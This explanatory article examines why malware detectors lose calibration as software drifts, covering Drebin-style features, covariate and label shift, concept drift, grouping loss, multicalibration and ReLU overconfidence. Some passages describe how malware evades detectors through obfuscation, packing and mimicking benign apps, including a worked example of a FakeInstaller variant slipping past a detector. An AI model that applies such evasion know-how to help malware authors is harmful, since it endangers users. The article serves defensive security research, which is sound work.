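# Why calibrated malware detectors become unreliable as software changes over time

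## What does a malware detector's confidence mean, and when is it calibrated?

Malware is software written to harm or rob the people who run it, and a malware detector is a program that classifies other programs as benign or malicious. Older detectors look for signatures, which are patterns copied from malware that analysts have already caught, so they miss malware that doesn't contain those patterns. Many newer detectors are statistical models trained on large collections of programs known to be benign or malicious. These models estimate the probability that a new program is malicious.

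Security companies need the probability that a program is malware as well as the verdict, because they cannot inspect every program by hand. The antivirus company Kaspersky counted 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, according to *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025). A company may therefore block a program scored 0.99 automatically and send one scored 0.55 to an analyst. This is sensible only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual proportions of malware. For example, 90% of the programs it scores 0.9 should be malware. Detectors tend to lose calibration as software changes after their training, even though their scores can stay as close to 0 or 1 as before.

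### From package file to probability

An Android app is distributed as a single zipped file called an Android package (APK). Its main contents are a manifest that declares what the app needs (permissions, hardware, background services), a file of compiled code, and folders of resources, native libraries and signatures (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021, *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*).

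FakeInstaller was a malware family (a group of samples with common code or behaviour) that was widespread in the early 2010s. Its creators hid their code inside copies of popular apps, which during installation sent text messages to premium numbers the creators owned. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced a detector that examines such apps without running them, and many later detectors reuse its method. Drebin collects eight sets of text strings. Four come from the app's manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system events the app listens for, such as the end of a reboot. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions in Android's API (its functions for app developers), the permissions the code actually uses, API calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses.

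The apps in the Drebin study contained about 545,000 different strings. Each app is represented as a list with one entry per string, which is one if the app contains the string and zero if it doesn't. Training gives every string a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points away, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains. The five strings that contribute most to the scores of FakeInstaller apps add 3.55 in total: the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), the telephony hardware component (0.57), the call sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission READ_PHONE_STATE (0.50).

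Drebin itself compares the sum with a threshold and stops there, so its score is not a probability. Detectors that output a probability need one more step. Suppose, for illustration, that the same weights belonged to such a detector, and that the app's remaining strings and a fixed constant contributed −1.35. The total is 2.20. This raw score is the logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

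σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so σ(2.20) = 0.90.

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a logit of 6.9 gives 0.999. The detector labels an app malicious if the probability is at least 0.5, meaning the logit is at least 0, so it labels our app, at 0.90, as malware. A neural network puts the list of zeros and ones through several layers of sums instead of one, but the last sum is still a logit, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability in the same way.

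Confidence is the probability the detector gives to the label it predicts. For the FakeInstaller app, the confidence is 0.90. For an app with a malware probability of 0.03, the detector predicts "benign" with a confidence of 0.97.

The sigmoid only guarantees a number between 0 and 1. Doubling every weight and the constant in the example would leave every app's verdict unchanged, since no logit would change sign, but it would raise the FakeInstaller app's score from 0.90 to 0.988. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which score is right. To find out, we need to count how many apps with similar scores are actually malware.

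### What there is to count

Counting requires labels, which in this field seldom come from a person who has studied the app. Most researchers use VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the example "34 of 72 engines flagged this file". Researchers choose their own cut-off to turn this count into a label.

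Such labels arrive late because automated analysis has queues and human analysts are even scarcer, as Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) point out in *ADAPT*. The labels also change after they arrive. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, reports on 14,423 Windows files that VirusTotal rescanned every day for more than a year. Engines often switched their verdicts, and over half of the switches were undone the next day. Of 115 academic papers surveyed in the same study, 104 used only one snapshot of the results. Waiting helps if one uses the number of engines that flag a file, which according to earlier work settles within about a year.

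*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) rechecked a million Android apps after they were first labelled. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 that had counted as malware, 1,108, or about 5%, now had a clean record. For 2022 it was only 4 out of 41,648, so the size of the problem varies a great deal from year to year. This limits what a calibration test can establish, because "90% are malware" means in practice that 90% had enough antivirus alarms on the day somebody checked.

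### The definition, with numbers

Li and colleagues give the formal version. Collect all programs x to which the detector assigns the same probability q. The detector is calibrated if, for every q between 0 and 1, the share of malware in that collection is q:

Pr(y = 1 | p(x) = q) = q,

where y is 1 for malware and 0 for benign programs, and p(x) is the detector's output.

Two hypothetical detectors score the same 1,000 apps. For simplicity, each detector assigns each of its scores to the same number of apps.

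| Score | Apps with that score | Malware among them, detector A | Malware among them, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 63 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 40 |

Detector A is calibrated in every row. Detector B is overconfident, most seriously at the two ends of the scale. Only 63% of the apps it scores 0.90 are malware, and the 700 apps it scores 0.02 include three times as much malware as that score implies. Both detectors have an average confidence of 94.5%. Detector A classifies 945 of the 1,000 apps correctly, which matches its confidence, while detector B classifies only 869 correctly. Real detectors rarely give two apps exactly the same score, so researchers group apps with similar scores before comparing those scores with the share of apps that are malware.

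Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that gives 0.51 to every malicious app and 0.49 to every benign one never makes a mistake, but it is badly calibrated because all the apps it scores 0.51 are malware. An analyst who trusted its scores would recheck every app unnecessarily. If 10% of apps are malware, a detector that gives every app 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but it never raises an alarm and its scores don't help an analyst decide which app to inspect first.

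### What people do with confidence

Safe automatic blocking depends on calibrated scores. Suppose a company blocks every app scored 0.99 or higher, 10,000 apps in all. If the detector is calibrated, the company can expect at most about 100 of them to be harmless. If only 90% of them are actually malware, it has blocked 1,000 harmless apps and could not tell from the scores alone.

Referral means withholding an uncertain prediction and passing the program on for closer study. In *Don't Trust Us*, Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026) trained a Drebin-style detector on apps that first reached VirusTotal between January 2024 and June 2025, and chose two thresholds using apps from the following three months. The detector labels apps that score below the lower threshold as benign and those above the upper one as malware, and refers those in between. It referred 6.7% of 4,760 apps from the last quarter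 of 2025 and was 89% accurate on the remainder, compared with about 86% for the best single threshold with no referral.

The referred apps were also hard for the next stage to classify. Massidda and colleagues ran a sample of them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing what an app does. When run automatically, the sandbox found no threat in 39 of 50 malicious apps. When a person operated the apps by hand, it still found no threat in 10 of the 50. Both ways, it classified most of the benign apps in the sample as malicious or suspicious. Referral therefore takes a lot of work, and it is worthwhile only if the uncertain group contains the detector's mistakes.

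Confidence scores can also help analysts choose which programs to label. Detectors need fresh labels for retraining, but analysts can supply only a few, so they usually label the apps the detector is least sure about. Herzog and colleagues test detectors with 50 to 400 labels a month. For this use, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. A score of 0.7 that should have been 0.8 does no harm as long as the apps the detector gets wrong rank among the most uncertain.

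Some systems train on their own most confident predictions as if they were labels, which removes the wait for analysts. But a confident mistake then becomes training data for the next version, which repeats it with more confidence. Researchers call this self-poisoning. DroidEvolver, an Android detector, updated itself in this way. Alam and colleagues recount that its performance collapsed suddenly when other researchers retested it with a realistic proportion of benign apps.

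Once a detector is in use, there are no labels for the new programs it receives. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the detector's own confidence is then the only available signal of how good its decisions are, which is why it matters whether that confidence stays reliable as programs change.

### Three names for change

Calibration always refers to a detector and a population of programs together. Detector A in the table is calibrated on those 1,000 apps, and nobody has promised anything about the next 1,000. Statisticians distinguish three ways in which the next batch can differ:

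- Temporal covariate shift is a change over time in which programs arrive, while the probability of malware given a program's features stays the same, as when some API calls become more common across apps of every sort.
- Label shift is a change in the share of malware, while the features typical of each class stay the same, as when a wave of already familiar malware doubles the malicious share of new submissions.
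- Concept drift is a change in the probability of malware given the same features, as when a new malware family appears whose features are indistinguishable from those of benign apps.

Security papers mostly ignore these distinctions. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, call all three "concept drift". They describe this as the custom of the field, because it is very hard in practice to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each. Alam and colleagues also use the term this way. Herzog and colleagues use "distribution shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms, and Li and colleagues prefer "dataset shift" as the umbrella term. In a malware paper, "concept drift" could therefore mean any of the three.

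*Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) treats the changes in malware as covariate shift only, whereas Alam and colleagues hold that evolving malware changes the relation between features and labels. A former malware analyst, writing in Towards Data Science's *Covariate Shift in Malware Classification*, reconciles the two positions in a way that seems right to me. If the input is the entire file, whether it is malware does not change when other files become more common. But detectors work with features, which discard some of the file's information.

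One example is a detector that looks only at the date stamped on a Windows program. If the malware in its training set is recent and the clean files are of all ages, a recent date is a good sign of malware. Then a software update fills a computer with new clean files. No existing file has changed from clean to malicious or back, but the probability of malware given a recent date has dropped sharply. The same can happen with the strings that Drebin uses as features. A change in which files are common (covariate shift) can therefore change the probability of malware given the features a detector sees (concept drift).

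### Why software does not stand still

Some of the change is not malicious. Google adds functions to Android and retires others, developers adopt new libraries and practices, and apps gain features with each update. Both benign and malicious apps change as a result. For example, a permission that was rare in ordinary apps may become common.

The mix of malware families also changes over time. Arp and colleagues tested how this affects a detector, Drebin, by removing one family at a time from the training data. Drebin had difficulty detecting a family when it had no examples of it, but putting just ten samples back improved average detection by more than 25 percent. The evidence is mixed on how fast new families replace old ones. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two well-known Android collections covering the same years. In one, new families steadily displaced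 those from the training year, 2014, between 2015 and 2018, while the other showed no clear trend. The two collections differ in how their makers selected and dated the apps. Industrial partners also told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware samples in circulation years after they first appeared.

Finally, malware authors change their programs on purpose. They earn money from infections, so they have a reason to evade whatever detector is in use. This separates malware from most other fields in which data drift. *HYDRA* (2026), a proposal for a more durable Android detector, lists the common techniques: obfuscation, which rewrites code so that its purpose is hard to read; packing, which wraps the real program in a compressed or encrypted shell; and code virtualisation, which translates it into instructions for a private interpreter. Some malware authors target the detector's inputs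 directly. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that obfuscates its manifest, the file from which Drebin takes four of its eight feature sets.

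## Why does calibration on old programs not carry over to new ones?

A calibration test measures the share of malware among programs with the same score. Those programs can be of very different kinds, so the result depends on the mix. If the mix later changes, the share of malware at that score can change too, even if the share within each kind stays the same.

### One score, several kinds of program

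Let η(x) be the true probability p(malware | x) for a program with features x, and let w(x) be the share of all programs that have those features. A detector gives the same score q to many different lists of features. The rate of malware among the programs scored q is the average of η over those lists, with each list counting in proportion to how common it is:

r(q) = Σ w(x) η(x) / Σ w(x), where both sums run over every x with p(x) = q.

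A detector is calibrated at a score q if a fraction q of the programs that receive that score are malicious. Under temporal covariate shift, the mix of programs changes over time, but the probability that a program with given features is malicious stays the same. Programs with the same score can have different probabilities of being malicious, so a change in the mix can change the fraction that are malicious, even though the detector still gives each program the same score.

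Suppose a detector assigns a malware probability of 0.90 to every app in two groups. Group A contains close copies of a known trojan, and 98% of them are malware. Group B contains apps that read and send text messages for various reasons, and 50% of them are malware. In the training year there are five apps from A for each one from B, so the share of malware across both groups is (5 × 0.98 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.90, and the detector is calibrated.

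| Apps from A : apps from B | Malware among apps scored 0.90 | The score of 0.90 is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 (training year) | 90% | calibrated |
| 1 : 1 | 74% | overconfident |
| only B | 50% | overconfident |
| only A | 98% | underconfident |

If a company blocks 1,000 apps scored 0.90, about 100 of them are harmless in the training year, but about 260 are harmless when malicious and harmless apps are equally common.

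As the last row shows, covariate shift can also make a detector too cautious. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, produced this effect with artificial data. They drew training and test points from two differently shaped distributions, kept the true probability of a positive label at each point the same, and calibrated a small neural network on the training data. Between 70% and 80% of the training points it scored from 0.7 to 0.8 were positive, but nearly all the test points in that range were. Recalibrating the network with training data could even make it worse calibrated on the test points. Errors on new malware still tend towards overconfidence because of how detectors score unfamiliar inputs.

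### Which scores survive a change of mix

Suppose a detector's score equals η(x), the true probability of malware, for every program x. Then every program scored q has a true probability of q, so the average over those programs is q however they are weighted. Such a detector stays calibrated under any covariate shift.

A detector stays calibrated under every change in the mix of programs only if its score always equals η(x), the probability that a program with features x is malware. If the score differs from η(x) for some x, the detector is miscalibrated on a population made up entirely of programs with those features, because the malware rate there is η(x).

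*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that a score is calibrated exactly when programs can be sorted into groups so that each program's score is the malware rate of its group. At one extreme, each distinct list of features is its own group, and the score is η(x). At the other, all programs are in one group, and each gets the overall share of malware, say 0.10. Real detectors are somewhere in between. Calibration survives if only the sizes of the groups change, but fails if the share of malware within a group changes.

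Without assumptions about the data, nobody can learn η(x) exactly. Gupta and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, a calibration method can offer a guarantee only if it produces a countable number of different scores, as methods that sort scores into bins do. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number, therefore has no such guarantee. The methods with the firmest guarantees put unlike programs into the same bin, so without a correction for the shift, the guarantee holds only while the mix of programs in each bin stays the same.

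### Grouping loss

Statisticians have a measure for the differences that a score hides. Let r be the malware rate at a program's score. The expected Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the label, splits into three parts:

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − r)²] + E[(r − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)].

The first part is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which is the spread of true probabilities among programs with the same score. The third is irreducible, because it would remain even if the detector knew η. For the apps scored 0.90 in the example, the parts are:

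| Apps from A : apps from B | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 0 | 0.0320 | 0.0580 | 0.0900 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.0256 | 0.0576 | 0.1348 | 0.2180 |

A calibration test in the training year measures only calibration loss and shows no problem. The grouping loss of 0.032 is the warning sign, because without it a change in the mix of programs could not have produced a calibration loss.

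Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes η, but Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound in *Beyond calibration*. They use a decision tree to split cases that share a confidence level into regions, then compare the share of correct predictions in each region. If the shares differ, there is grouping loss. If they don't, there may still be grouping loss that the tree missed.

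Most of 15 image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Grouping loss means that images with the same score differ in how likely the prediction is to be correct. The classifiers had little or none on the standard ImageNet test photos. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it had not trained on and no sign of it on the five it had. Recalibration did not fix the problem. One image classifier, ConvNeXt, looked well calibrated afterwards but was strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. Recalibration gives images with the same score the same new score, so it cannot separate them.

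These results are for images and text, and malware detectors may behave differently. But the pattern suggests that the problem would be hard to find in advance. If group B had been only 1% of the apps with that score in the training year, the malware rate among those apps would have been 97.5%, and a calibrated detector would have scored them all 0.975. The grouping loss would have been about 0.002, which is easy to overlook. If B then grew to the same size as A, the malware rate would fall to 74%, as before.

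### Calibration group by group

If the trouble comes from groups that share a score, an obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group. This is multicalibration, which researchers first developed to make predictions fair to subgroups of people. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, state the condition as

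E[(y − p(x)) h(x) | p(x) = q] = 0

for every score q and every function h in a chosen collection. If h is 1 for apps in group B and 0 for all others, this is ordinary calibration within B. The example detector fails, because half of the group B apps are malware and it scores them 0.90. A multicalibrated detector would give A 0.98 and B 0.50, and would then be right for any mix of the two.

The function h can also be a weight, which makes the link to covariate shift exact. Let h(x) be the density ratio, meaning how common x is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. When the mix goes from 5 : 1 to 1 : 1, the ratio is 0.6 for A and 3 for B. Using these weights on the old data gives

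(5/6) × 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.90) + (1/6) × 3 × (0.50 − 0.90) = 0.04 − 0.20 = −0.16,

which is exactly the gap between 0.74 and 0.90. So if the collection contains the density ratio and the condition holds on the old data, the detector is also calibrated on the new data. Nobody needs to know beforehand which of the shifts in the collection will occur.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) used multicalibration to carry estimates from one population to another in *Universal adaptability*. Their algorithm searches for a group on which the predictions are too high or too low, corrects them there, and repeats until it finds no more such groups. They trained a model on one US health survey and used it to estimate 15-year mortality in another with a different demographic make-up. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) missed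 the second figure by 1.11 percentage points, and by 0.52 after multicalibration. But for people over 75, the error rose from 0.51 to 2.19 points.

The theorem in their main text concerns a population's average outcome and assumes a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which doesn't hold the score fixed. For malware, this theorem would give a good estimate of the share of malicious apps in a new month, but ensuring that 90% of the apps scored 0.90 are malicious requires the stronger condition above.

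The choice of groups also matters. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues created several kinds of artificial shift. When they searched for groups with decision trees, the errors were small if a decision tree had also generated the shift, but considerable if a logistic formula had. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) similarly conclude from theory that calibration carries over to the extent that the algorithm's learned functions can represent the density ratio. They also warn that too many rounds of correction make the predictions less accurate, so the algorithm has to stop early.

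For malware, the most important groups may not exist yet when somebody trains the detector. Haque and colleagues counted 1,380 malware families in Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and only ten appeared in every year up to 2024. More than 150,000 samples had no family name. If programs with features x were absent from the old data, the density ratio has a zero in its denominator, and we cannot learn how many of the new ones are malicious by reweighting or regrouping old programs.

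### When only the share of malware changes

Label shift, in which only the share of malware, π, changes, is easier to deal with. By Bayes' rule,

η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = [p(x | malware) / p(x | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket is the same in the old and new populations, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. If the new share is π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

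Suppose a detector calibrated when 10% of apps were malware gives an app a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If the share of malware falls to 5%, the odds are multiplied by (1/19) / (1/9) = 9/19, which gives 81 to 19, or a probability of 0.81. If the share falls to 1%, the probability is 0.45, and the detector should no longer label the app as malware. In logits, the correction adds the same number to every score, about −0.75 for the move from 10% to 5%.

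The correction matters even if nothing has changed in the world, because researchers choose the share of malware in their datasets. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps each year so that their dataset would include many kinds of malware. If a detector calibrated on such a dataset is then used in a market where 10% of apps are malware, a score of 0.90 should be corrected to 0.50.

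Grouping loss does no harm here. A score is computed from features, so if the features typical of each class are stable, the scores typical of each class are too. The odds correction therefore works on any calibrated score, even one that gives A and B the same score.

Correcting for a change in the share of malware requires knowing the new share, which can be estimated without new labels. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares two families of methods for this. The simpler one uses the detector's known error rates. If the detector flags 90% of malware and 2% of benign apps, and this month it flags 6.4% of all apps, the estimated share of malware is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 5%.

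This method gives a badly wrong estimate if the malware itself has changed. Suppose malware is still 10% of apps, but the detector now catches only half of it. The detector flags 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.8% of apps, so the method estimates that malware has fallen to about 5.5% of apps. The correction then lowers every score, even though the detector is already missing more malware than before.

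Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed under 2% of the malware from those years but an average of 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, while its false alarm rate stayed at 2% to 3%. If only the share of malware among apps had changed (label shift), the detector would have missed the same proportion of malware, so something else must have changed too.

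### When the same features come to mean something else

In concept drift, η(x) itself changes. One cause, according to *DRMD* (2025), a proposal for a detector that copes with drift, is that malware adapts to look more like benign apps. Suppose that 2% of the apps with a certain list of features were malware in the training year, and that malware authors then copy that list until the figure is 40%. Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift by giving old examples more or less weight, but it gives every old app with that list the same weight, so its estimate stays at 2%. New labels can show that the rate has risen.

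Unlabelled programs may not reveal that anything has changed. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that if the features are as common as before and only the probability of malware given those features has changed, no test on unlabelled data can detect the change.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to some changes in η by letting h depend on the label as well as the features. Under covariate shift, η(x) is always multicalibrated, but once h depends on the label, there may be no multicalibrated score. For example, if h is the label itself, only a detector that never makes a mistake would be multicalibrated. The collection of functions h must also contain the ratio between the new and old populations, labels included, so somebody would have to anticipate how malware writers will adapt. Even then, the guarantee is only that no remapping of the scores would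 make them much more accurate on the new data.

### Is malware drift really covariate shift?

Researchers differ on whether η(x) stays fixed as malware evolves. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) considers only shifts that leave η(x) unchanged, while *CITADEL* (2025) allows the inputs, η(x), or both to change.

We can compare these positions by treating the stream of programs as a mixture of kinds, such as malware families and types of benign app. Each kind has its typical features and is either malicious or benign. For now, let only the proportions of the kinds change. If no two kinds ever share a list of features, η(x) is always 0 or 1 and never changes, so the result is covariate shift. If the proportions change between malware and benign programs but not within either group, the result is label shift. If a malicious kind and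 a benign kind share a list of features, a change in their proportions can change η(x), which is concept drift, as with the recent date stamps on Windows programs.

Suppose 40% of the apps in one malware family and 1% of benign apps have the feature list x, and no other malware has it. When the family makes up 2% of all apps and benign apps make up 90%, the probability that an app with x is malware is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.009) = 47%. If the family grows to 6% and benign apps fall to 86%, the probability rises to 74%, even though the features of each kind of app have not changed.

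Calibration on new programs depends a good deal on how often malicious and benign programs have the same features. Haque and colleagues kept 4,561 of 9.7 million different strings. In *McNdroid*, a dataset of 858,859 Android apps, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) reduced 501,525 static features to 2,390, using only strings that occurred in the 2013 training data. If an app's distinctive strings first appeared after 2013, the detector cannot use them. *A New Android Malware Detection Approach Using Bayesian Classification* (2016) reports an early case of such overlap between malicious and benign apps. When the detector used few features, some malicious apps had none of them, and neither did many benign apps, so the detector missed the malicious ones.

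Labels are another source of instability. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, found 145 clusters of programs with identical structural fingerprints but different antivirus results. In one cluster, the programs shared a signing certificate, an app identifier, a list of 24 libraries and a control server address, yet antivirus engines flagged only some of them. Labels can also change over time. When Haque and colleagues rechecked Android malware from 2017, about 5% of the labels had changed. If the old labels have had years to settle and the new ones have not, the measured probability of malware given x can differ between the two periods even if no program has changed.

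The proportion of malware in the data also changes. Haque and colleagues couldn't find enough malware to keep their classes balanced in 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. When a detector is tested on those years, the share of malware changes partly because of how the researchers collected the apps.

Finally, malware and benign apps themselves change. Kamol and colleagues compared malware and benign apps separately, each year against 2013, and found that the features of both had drifted, which is further evidence against pure label shift. The largest change was in the features of benign apps that describe which functions call which others. Because the false alarm rate stayed low, Haque and colleagues had suggested that benign apps behave more consistently over time. Both findings can be true, since benign apps can change a lot without starting to resemble malware.

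Kamol and colleagues call the overall movement of features "covariate shift", but they measured it without labels, so the measurement can't show whether η(x) stayed fixed. Haque and colleagues could follow ten malware families from year to year. Most kept fairly stable features, but the features of three (umpay, fakeapp and dnotua) fluctuated strongly, especially around 2017 and 2018.

Covariate shift is therefore at best an approximation for malware. It is most plausible over short periods, when the features are detailed and familiar families change in proportion. Over several years, a mixture of changes is more realistic. Familiar kinds of program become more or less common, the share of programs that are malware changes, some features come to indicate something different, and new kinds of program appear. The detector still scores these new kinds, even though the old data contains no malware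 rate for them.

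## Why are detectors confident when wrong, and why does entropy not warn?

A detector scores a new kind of program with weights it learned from other programs, and the calculation does not move the score towards 0.5 when the program is unfamiliar. Scores for unfamiliar programs are often close to 0 or 1, partly because training makes the weights too large and partly because detectors ignore much of what is new in an app.

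### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is usually the negative log-likelihood for detectors that output a probability. For a malicious app with logit z, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). The FakeInstaller app, with a logit of 2.20, has a loss of 0.105. If all the weights and the constant double, its logit becomes 4.40 and its loss falls to 0.012. A second doubling reduces the loss to 0.00015.

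Once a detector labels every training program correctly, training can always lower the loss further by scaling up the weights. As in the earlier doubling example, this makes the scores more extreme without changing any verdict. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is σ(z) − y, which shrinks as the score approaches the label but never reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum. Detectors with as many features as Drebin reach this stage easily, because training can often fit every label with that many weights.

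To see how large the logits should be, suppose they all have the same size s, whether positive or negative, and a share ε of the verdicts is wrong. The average loss is

(1 − ε) ln(1 + e^(−s)) + ε ln(1 + e^s),

which is lowest at s = ln((1 − ε) / ε), where the confidence is exactly 1 − ε. The best size is 2.20 if 10% of the verdicts are wrong and 4.60 if 1% are wrong. If none are wrong, there is no best size, because larger is always better.

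Training on programs that the detector already gets right makes its logits too large for any program it might get wrong. Developers can correct this with held-out programs from the same period. If 1% of the verdicts on those programs are wrong, the correction lowers the logits to about 4.60, which corresponds to 99% confidence. But if 10% of the verdicts on next year's programs are wrong, the detector is still 99% confident, and its logits are about twice as large as they should be.

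Many developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the loss. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) says weight decay is well known to reduce overconfidence, and uses it for every image classifier trained in the paper. But even with small weights, a logit can be large if the inputs are large.

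### What a neural network does far from its training data

Most neural networks apply a function called ReLU to the sums in each layer except the last. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each sum is either on or off. As long as no sum switches, the whole network is equivalent to a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant:

z(x) = v · x + a.

Each pattern of on and off sums applies in one region of the input space, with its own v and a. There are finitely many regions, and they are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the input moves outwards in a straight line, crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one. There, the logit is α(v · x) + a. Unless v · x is zero, the logit goes to plus or minus infinity as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1.

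Suppose that in the last region the logit is 0.8α − 1.4. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves it:

| α | Logit | Score | Score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 14.6 | above 0.999999 | 0.999 |

Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. They conclude that neither temperature scaling nor rejecting low-confidence predictions can expose such inputs. By contrast, the confidence of a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples, falls to chance level far from them. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the result for ReLU networks to cases where a single feature grows while the others stay the same.

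Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight, although other values might fit the training data almost as well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead use a Gaussian distribution around the trained values, and show that it is enough to do this in the last layer. Let φ be the numbers that enter that layer, μ its trained weights and Σ the covariance of those weights. Averaging over the possible weights gives approximately the logit

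z̃ = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ),

where φᵀΣφ is the variance of the original logit. If φ becomes very large, the numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so the adjusted logit approaches a constant.

Suppose the original logit is 3 and its variance is 2. The adjustment lowers the score from 0.953 to 0.904. If φ becomes ten times larger, the original logit is 30 and its score is almost 1, while the adjusted score is 0.967, which is close to its limit but still high. A variance of 20 would lower that limit to 0.745, but it would also lower the score of the familiar input, before φ was scaled, to 0.733. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that too wide a distribution makes a classifier underconfident near its training data. The adjustment never changes the sign of the logit, so a wrong "benign" remains "benign", only with less confidence.

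The theorem fits Android detectors badly. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Ulmer and Cinà say that discrete features still need separate work. Every feature in Drebin is 0 or 1, so an unfamiliar app is an unusual combination of known values. Its logit can still be far from zero because the weights add up. Suppose a new advertising library adds 40 strings to an app, each with a weight of −0.1. Their total of −4 would, by itself, give a malware probability of 0.02, even if no training app contained more than a few of these strings. The theorem is more relevant to neural networks that use numerical features such as file size, because a new file can be larger than any in the training data.

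### New malware that looks ordinary

A Drebin-style detector ignores strings that do not occur in its training data. *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024) compared 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 with apps from the first three months of 2020. In the newer apps, 60% of the distinct activity names (activities are an app's screens) were new, as were 34% of the network addresses and 33% of the requested permissions. None of the API calls or hardware components were new, because those come from a list that Android defines.

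Minnei and colleagues also trained a detector without the names of app components, the strings that change the most. It caught less malware in every later quarter than the detector trained on all the strings, and its alarms were about equally reliable, so the unstable strings were useful.

Reserving inputs for strings that do not yet occur in any training app would not help. The training signal for a weight is proportional to its input, so a weight whose input is always zero gets no signal. It keeps its starting value, apart from any weight decay, so when the string does appear, its effect on the score is either zero or arbitrary.

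Suppose a new version of FakeInstaller sends the same text messages with code that contains none of the five strings that pointed most strongly to malware. Its logit falls from 2.20 to −1.35, its score falls to 0.21, and the detector calls it benign with 79% confidence. If the attackers then put it inside a popular app whose strings add −2 to the logit, the logit falls to −3.35 and the confidence in "benign" rises to 97%. The detector becomes more confident because its inputs now look like those of an ordinary app, even though the app does the same harm as before.

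Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, saw something similar with a real malware family. They trained a neural network on benign apps and two malware families, airpush and fakeinst, to place apps from the same group close together and apps from different groups far apart. When they gave it samples from a third family, admogo, it placed half of them inside or near the region of benign apps. They attribute this to the large majority of benign apps in realistic data. When they changed the training so that all malware families lay near one another, the admogo samples landed among the malware.

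Some methods use distance to find drifted apps. CADE, for example, measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known group and treats distant apps as suspect. Herzog and colleagues tested it on Android apps from 2022 to 2024 and found that its detector's errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances from the centres. New malware that lacks the familiar signs of malware would produce this pattern.

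Such errors also tend to come in groups, since apps from one family share much of their code. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) found that the rise of two malware families explained most of the drop in performance on the dataset it examined, according to the abstract published by King's College London's *CYS Research Seminar* (2023).

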